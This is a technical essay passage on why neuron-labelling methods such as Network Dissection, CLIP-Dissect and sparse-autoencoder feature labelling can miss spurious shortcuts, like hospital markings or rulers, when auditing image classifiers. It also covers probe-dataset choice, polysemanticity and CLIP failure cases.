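Having the right word in the vocabulary does not help if no probe image shows the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier with a unit that supposedly detects lung opacity but really responds to one hospital's markings. Suppose an auditor probes this unit with X-rays from other hospitals, none of which has the marking. The program still selects the fifteen images with the highest activations, but the unit responds only weakly even to these, perhaps because a cable slightly resembles the marking. If many of them happen to show cloudy lungs, the unit may get the label "lung opacity", and the auditor will approve it.

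Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar situation, but not with unit labels. They trained a network to estimate age from hand X-rays and added a hospital's tag to every training image of one age group. They ranked a list of concepts by their importance to this network and to a normal one. When the list did not include the tag, they found no statistically significant difference between the two rankings. In their 200-user study, participants who did not know a spurious signal might be present also failed to clearly reject faulty dog-breed classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still detect unknown signals, so the result may not hold for every method.

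### How relative thresholds hide the gap

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the top 0.5% of its activations on the probe dataset are above it. If the activation maps have a million positions in total, 5,000 of them are above the threshold, whether the activations there are around 9 or around 0.6. The IoU depends only on where these positions are, so a unit that hardly responds to any probe image can still count as a detector for "cable".

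La Rosa and Gilpin still used this threshold in 2025, applying it to scene classifiers with three probe datasets, including Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes. A unit that responds to swimming pools would have a top 0.5% of its activations on those scenes too. This matters little for their comparison of search methods, but it would matter to an auditor using the labels.

CLIP-Dissect has the same problem because it selects the 100 top-activating images by rank, however weak their activations are. A unit whose negative values are set to zero may have an activation of zero on every probe image. Its top 100 are then whichever images the sorting program lists first, and the unit still gets a label.

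Comparing the strength of the activations with those on the training data exposes the gap. Let $\bar{a}_k(D)$ be the average of unit $k$'s 15 highest activations on dataset $D$. An auditor can calculate

$$r_k = \frac{\bar{a}_k(\text{probe images})}{\bar{a}_k(\text{training images})}$$

If the hospital unit averages 0.6 on its top probe images and 9 on its top training images, the ratio is 0.07. The label describes responses far weaker than those the unit produced in training, so the auditor should discard it and look at the top training images, which show the marking. Ratios somewhat below 1 are normal because training sets are usually larger and so contain more extreme images, but a ratio far below those of other units in the layer is a warning sign. A ratio near 1 does not prove that the trigger is present in the probe images, since a polysemantic unit may respond just as strongly to something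 else in them.

### CLIP-Dissect's results by probe dataset

Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of the same ImageNet classifier with different probe images and a fixed vocabulary. The table shows the average similarity between label and class name when the program chose from 20,000 common words, and the share of correct labels when it chose from the class names.

| Probe images | Similarity, 20,000 words | Correct labels, class names |
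|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.39 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.53 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 0.52 | 95.4% |

Replacing ImageNet's images with Broden's lowered the similarity by 0.13, slightly more than cutting the vocabulary from 20,000 words to 3,000 did. CIFAR-100's images are only 32 pixels wide, which probably also made its labels worse. A lack of images doesn't explain its low score, because its training set has 50,000, as many as ImageNet's validation set. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images changed almost nothing, which suggests that an auditor can add images from other sources without much harm to the existing labels.

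Oikarinen and Weng also report that CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that no probe image shows. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, the method gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly labelled two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A random choice among 1,000 class names would be right 0.1% of the time, so a unit's weak responses carry information. Presumably the heron units responded weakly to the same dolphin pictures that CLIP scored as slightly similar to herons.

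This result is weaker evidence for an audit than it seems. All of the units were output units, trained to distinguish one breed or species from the others. The label "little blue heron" can't come from a list of single words, so the vocabulary probably contained the class names. CIFAR-100 also contains many other animals that partly resemble dogs and birds. For the method to flag a hospital marking, the marking would have to be in the vocabulary and resemble something in the probe images, and CLIP would have to detect the resemblance. Even in this favourable test, more than 60% of the dog and bird units got a wrong label, and their top-activating images can't show which labels are wrong. For example, an auditor who saw "little blue heron" next to images of dolphins would probably reject the label even though it is correct.

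### One network, two sets of labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label the units of one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the image collections that make up Broden. Of the 123 units that passed the IoU threshold with both, 60 got very different labels, though the count is 69 in the paper's appendix. The table shows four of the 123 units.

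| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

An auditor with only ADE20k would have seen the label "tent" for a unit that matches buses far better in Pascal. The low IoU of 0.042 is some warning that the label fits poorly, but the label "pool table" for unit 446 has one of the highest scores in the study.

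Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that polysemanticity does not explain these units, because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a low IoU can also mean that the concept is rare. Since the threshold always keeps 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04 even if the unit responds to nothing else. The two collections also use different concept lists, so some labels may have changed because a concept was missing from one list.

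Pascal's and ADE20k's images differ considerably. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The choice of dataset also changed the explanations of whole classes. With ADE20k, the concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" included grandstands and an ice rink, but with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road".

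Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations hold only for images like those in the probe dataset, and recommend probe images that resemble the training data. To measure this resemblance, they retrained the classifier's output layer on each probe dataset to imitate the original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset, agreement was 89.3%. This check is useful for finding large differences, but it can miss a single absent trigger. If the images used to measure agreement also come from the probe dataset, none of them contains the trigger, so its absence cannot lower the agreement.

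### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* shows how convincing a label based on one dataset can look. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took single neurons from the last layer of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences showed characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would have had a clear, plausible label for the neuron. Across four datasets, the sampled neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

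Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. Within each region, similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a theme. Annotators agreed there was a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Annotators sometimes saw patterns that others did not.

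If image networks behave the same way, the hospital unit's top probe images could share a clear theme even though none of them shows the unit's trigger. That theme would be poor evidence for the label. Zhou and colleagues found that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do, which gives some reason to expect a weaker effect in vision.

Activation strength would not always expose the illusion. In 38% of comparisons between two datasets, the range of a neuron's ten highest activations on one dataset overlapped with the range on the other. In those cases, unrelated sentences activated the neuron about equally strongly, and someone would have to read both sets of sentences to see the difference.

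*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of language models, checks that a neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. Auditors could similarly use images from several hospitals and check that a neuron's top images come from at least two of them. Passing this check makes a label more credible, but the check can't reveal a marking that appears in none of the hospitals' images.

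### Recent evidence from vision models

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in image networks. The comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes closest to doing this, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated that comparison with newer labelling methods.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tests whether labels carry over to images from a new source. It labelled 64 units using photographs from one dataset, then collected new pictures of each labelled concept from Google Images. For 32 units, at least 80% of the new pictures activated the unit. The other labels may have been wrong from the start, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of probe images matters. The 80% threshold also doesn't measure how often a unit responds to other concepts. One unit that passed, "snowy mountain", was active on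 95% of the new pictures of its concept but also on 53% of other pictures.

Resampling a probe dataset, as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* does, cannot bring in a missing trigger, but the paper's mathematics shows how quickly the evidence weakens as a concept becomes rare. If a concept appears in a share $\rho$ of $n$ probe images, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the measured AUC is within

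$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

of the true value. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.03 for a concept in 5% of images and 0.19 for one in 0.1%. If no image shows the concept, the AUC doesn't exist. In the paper's simulations, the IoU was much more reliable than the AUC for rare concepts, so it is a better choice for triggers that appear in only a few images.

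### Where to find the missing images

The training data is the best first source of probe images, because a network can learn a shortcut only from images that show the trigger. If developers trained the network on one dataset and then adapted it to another, the auditor needs both. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and only 50,000 validation images, but the extra computing is manageable for a fast method such as CLIP-Dissect. Access is a bigger obstacle, since a hospital may not be allowed to share its X-rays. The trigger and the class may also nearly always appear together in the training images, which makes it uncertain which of them a neuron's label should name.

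Held-out images from the same source are a reasonable substitute. Bouanani and colleagues used the test portion of a skin-lesion collection for their medical experiment. However, such a set can still miss a rare trigger. If a marking appears in one in 5,000 images, a random sample of 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing none.

Probe images from the site where the classifier will be used can reveal triggers that are rare in the training data, such as a new scanner's border. But they may lack the trigger behind the original shortcut. If a classifier learned to recognise a disease by one hospital's tag, it may miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the tag, and probe images from the second hospital would never strongly activate the unit that detects the tag. The probe set should therefore include both training and deployment images.

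Adding images by hand or generating them from text works only if someone, or a language model, thinks of the trigger first. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* found its implant unit with a set of 84 mammograms assembled to study implants, 42 with implants and 42 without. Since CLIP-Dissect's rule takes up to 100 images, all 84 counted as top-activating images. At least four of the unit's top five images showed implants, but this would happen 18% of the time with a unit that ignored implants. A small set can therefore give a weak test even when someone has guessed the trigger. Enlarging the probe dataset automatically does not supply a missing trigger either, because the crops that Bai and colleagues add contain nothing that was not in the original images.

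Some methods avoid the guess by optimising an image to activate the unit as strongly as possible. In principle, this could reproduce the hospital's marking without any picture of it, but the results are hard to rely on. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three such methods on the same neuron and finds that their images differ drastically and often turn into textures. Seeing something like lettering in such an image gives an auditor reason to search the training data for tags, but is not enough to label the unit.

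## Shortcuts that no single unit carries

A network may detect scale bars through the combined activations of many units, even if the vocabulary contains "scale bar" and the probe images show plenty of bars. *Network Dissection* noted in 2017 that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units, and it also tests how much single units matter.

### Mixing the units of a layer

Earlier research had found that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units, which would make labelling single units rather arbitrary. *Network Dissection* tested this on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, replacing the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted sum of all the original units, and the weights form a rotation $Q$. If $f(x)$ is the layer's original output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the mixed layer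 outputs $r = Qf(x)$. Reversing the rotation before applying $g$ gives $g(Q^T r) = g(f(x))$, so the network's answer is the same as the original's on every image.

The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, and the number fell steadily as the rotation increased. Training had therefore aligned this layer's units with human concepts much better than chance would. But the experiment counts only concepts that match some unit, so it doesn't show that every concept the layer represents has its own unit.

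The mixed network should also worry an auditor because it relies on exactly the same shortcuts as the original, but a list of its labels would contain only a fifth as many concepts.

An invented example with two units shows how a shortcut can disappear from the labels. Unit A has an activation of 1 if a skin image contains a scale bar, unit B has an activation of 1 if the image contains hairs, and the melanoma score is $2A$. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives $A' = (A + B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $B' = (B - A)/\sqrt{2}$, and the same score is now $\sqrt{2}(A' - B')$.

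| Image shows | A | B | A′ | B′ | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale bar | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2 |
| Hairs | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

If hairs are far more common than scale bars and few images show both, most images that activate A′ and all images that activate B′ show hairs. Both units would probably be labelled "hairs", although the score depends only on the bar. The bar shows most clearly in the negative activation of B′, which methods based on top-activating images ignore.

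An auditor can also miss a shortcut spread over many units because each unit falls below the auditor's cut-off. Suppose an auditor ignores every unit that supplies less than 2% of the class output. If 40 units each supplied 1% of the output in response to a cart, the cart would account for 40% of the output, but the auditor would examine none of those units. Labelling units in groups, as FALCON can, helps only if the units that carry the shortcut end up in the same group.

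### Units with more than one role

A polysemantic unit causes a different problem, because one label has to cover several unrelated concepts. With SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues measure this by dividing a unit's top-activating images into two clusters of similar pictures. They add up the image vectors in each cluster to get $v_1$ and $v_2$, and compute

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

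If one cluster shows horses and the other shows source tags, the cosine might be 0.3 and the score 0.7. For two breeds of horse, the cosine might be 0.9 and the score only 0.1. In user studies with over 218 participants, this and related measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

The score can still miss a second concept that activates the unit less strongly. Suppose a unit activates at 8 to 10 on 200 pictures of horns and at about 5 on 2,000 pictures of carts. All of its 30 top-activating images show horns, so the score is low and the label is "horns". An auditor would count the unit as valid for "ox", even if it also raises the model's output for "ox" whenever a cart appears. Looking at images from the middle of the unit's activation range would reveal the carts.

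### Which networks have clearer units

Dreyer and colleagues also measured clarity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a unit's top-activating images. Among common ImageNet classifiers, ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. ResNets set negative values to zero, so a high activation tends to go with one particular pattern. Many vision transformers don't set negative values to zero, which Dreyer and colleagues think allows a single unit to carry several superimposed signals.

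A network's size and training also affect how clear its units are. A narrow network such as the ResNet-18 may have too few units for all its concepts, which would make polysemantic units more likely. In the ox audit, the VGG-16 had many units that fitted neither the valid nor the spurious list, partly for this reason. A ResNet-50 trained for longer had clearer units than an ordinary one. The ordinary network used one unit for a mop-like texture to recognise both komondors and mops, while the longer-trained network had a unit specific to komondors.

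A unit can serve two classes without being polysemantic. The mop unit, for example, serves both mops and komondors because a komondor's coat looks like a mop. Low clarity is also ambiguous, since a unit may mix concepts or respond to an abstract pattern whose examples have little else in common.

Penalising high activations during training made units less polysemantic, but an auditor usually receives a finished network.

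### Labelling sparse autoencoder features

For a finished network, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$x = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, and $a_i(x)$ is its activation on the image. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training reduces this error while keeping most activations at zero. A program can then sort the probe images by $a_i$ and label the feature as it would label a unit.

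Sparse autoencoder features can recover concepts that single units miss. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier known for units that detect curves. The resulting features included curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and some features separated the roles of polysemantic units.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied the same approach to CLIP's vision transformers. Their autoencoders had 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for an image. They labelled the features with SemanticLens's method, using the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. For one CLIP model, this produced 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions in data. The comparison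 favours the autoencoders because principal component analysis can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions. Most features had low clarity, although those with high activations tended to be clearer.

### Surprising features in CLIP

To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with the vector of each class name. Dreyer and colleagues wanted to know how much each feature contributes to the resulting cosine similarity $y$. They estimate the effect of setting feature $j$ to zero by multiplying its activation by the gradient of $y$:

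$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient is 0.01, removing it should lower the similarity by about 0.02. A simpler method, the logit lens, compares only the feature's direction with the text, so a watermark feature gets the same score whether or not the image has a watermark. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, deleting the features with the highest $R_j$ lowered the similarity more than deleting those the logit lens ranked highest.

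The study combines these scores with two tests for unexpected features. One looks for features with high relevance that match the expected texts poorly, as measured by SemanticLens's label score. The other uses high activation instead of relevance, so it can search a whole model without choosing a class. The researchers found features for concepts including clip art, game renderings, image captions, watermarks and car logos.

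The other test looks for features that matter more than usual. For each class, the program calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a feature's relevance on about 200 training images of the class. It then takes images of other things that CLIP nevertheless matches closely with the class name, and computes

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

If a feature's relevance is usually 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a relevance of 0.030 gives $z = 4$, above the threshold of 3. For example, a feature for construction machinery should hardly matter on pictures of the bird called a crane. If it matters a lot on a picture of the machine, CLIP has probably confused the two meanings of "crane".

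Dreyer and colleagues reviewed the flagged features by hand and listed 232 failures of four kinds. They measured the probability that a real picture of the class scores higher than a misleading one (the AUC) and tested whether a fuller description of the class would raise it.

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Change in AUC with a fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.135 |
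| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.001 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the wording of the class name, and better wording helps with them. Rewording did not help with the spurious correlations, which are the cases closest to the shortcuts in an ordinary classifier. The evaluation also used 50 spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. Dreyer and colleagues don't specify whether the 57 include these 50, so the number of newly discovered shortcuts could be much smaller.

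### A red hue in skin images

CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations when it compared images with class names than when researchers trained a linear classifier on its image vectors. Dreyer and colleagues trained such a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other lesions, using vectors from a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. Two of the most influential features for the non-melanoma class responded to a red or pink hue in the background, and they accounted for an average of 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance.

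Doubling the red channel of the test images reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier evidently treated red as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma, as the relevance scores had suggested. In the earlier audit of a VGG-16, the relevance scores also linked red to lesions other than melanoma, but reddening the images had the opposite effect. As in that audit, the edit changed the colour of the lesion as well as the background, so the result may not be due to the background alone.

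To repair the classifier, the researchers used one of the two features to sort non-melanoma images into a very red group and a less red group. They took the difference between the groups' average vectors as a "red" direction. They retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of this direction to the image vectors, so that redness no longer predicted the diagnosis. After retraining, reddening the test images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

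The repair doesn't require a single feature to represent the whole shortcut. The difference between the two groups' averages contains everything in CLIP's vectors that changes with redness, including any part that the autoencoder assigned to other features. It also contains any other differences between the groups, so an auditor should check that the repair hasn't removed valid evidence.

### What an autoencoder may leave out

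The main objection to using sparse autoencoders in an audit is that their features depend on the training images and on the number of features allowed. A rare shortcut may not get a feature because it hardly affects the average reconstruction error. If a hospital tag appeared in one in every 10,000 images, a dedicated feature that halved the error on those images would lower the average error by 0.005%. If dog pictures made up a tenth of the dataset, a feature that reduced the error on all of them by 1% would lower the average by 0.1%, 20 times as much.

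Adding more features may not solve this problem. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* tried different sizes for its cross-layer transcoder, a network related to sparse autoencoders. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's computation better, but their features were less likely to have a single meaning, so the researchers chose 6,144 features as a compromise. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' feature maps of the same language model disagreed, but it gives no figures.

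Filters can also remove rare features. In their analysis of clarity, Dreyer and colleagues kept only the 17,455 of 30,000 features that were active on at least 20 images. Many of the excluded 42% may never be active, but a feature for a rare tag could be among them. Dreyer and colleagues also required at least ten images with a nonzero activation in their test for unusual relevance.

If a concept has no feature, its effect may be in the error $\varepsilon(x)$. An auditor can calculate the error's relevance for each image, as for a feature, and inspect the images where this relevance is high.

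### Are single units cleaner than they seemed?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether such a decomposition is necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons have one main job. Its best-known estimate, about 90%, is for the language model Qwen3-32B and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found neurons easy to describe concisely.

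The essay also discusses a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks a V shape connects the two. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If this reading is right, some apparently polysemantic units have a single meaning that a vocabulary of object names can't express.

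In the original InceptionV1, Cammarata found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had units for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than units that combined unrelated concepts. Broad units would be easier to label, but they can still hide a shortcut. For example, a unit for "thin dark marks on skin" represents a single concept that includes both hairs and rulers.

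In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied language models at Anthropic and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They measured what a neuron contributes, whereas a label describes what activates it. One neuron added the name "John" both in text about the author of a Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. By the same standard, a vision unit that supports "horse" in response to both horses and source tags would count as clean, even though it would be a shortcut.

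Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose. He is also concerned that a complete picture of a neuron is hard to guarantee, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The second objection is more serious for an audit, because a neuron's rare response may be the one that matters.

A model may rely on a shortcut spread across several units even if none of them has a suspicious label. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. If image classifiers work similarly, a melanoma classifier could detect rulers through units labelled "parallel lines" and "digits". Both labels could be accurate without either unit standing out as a ruler detector. An auditor who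 suspects that the model relies on rulers can test this by pasting one into skin images, then restoring the earlier activations of all the units that changed together.
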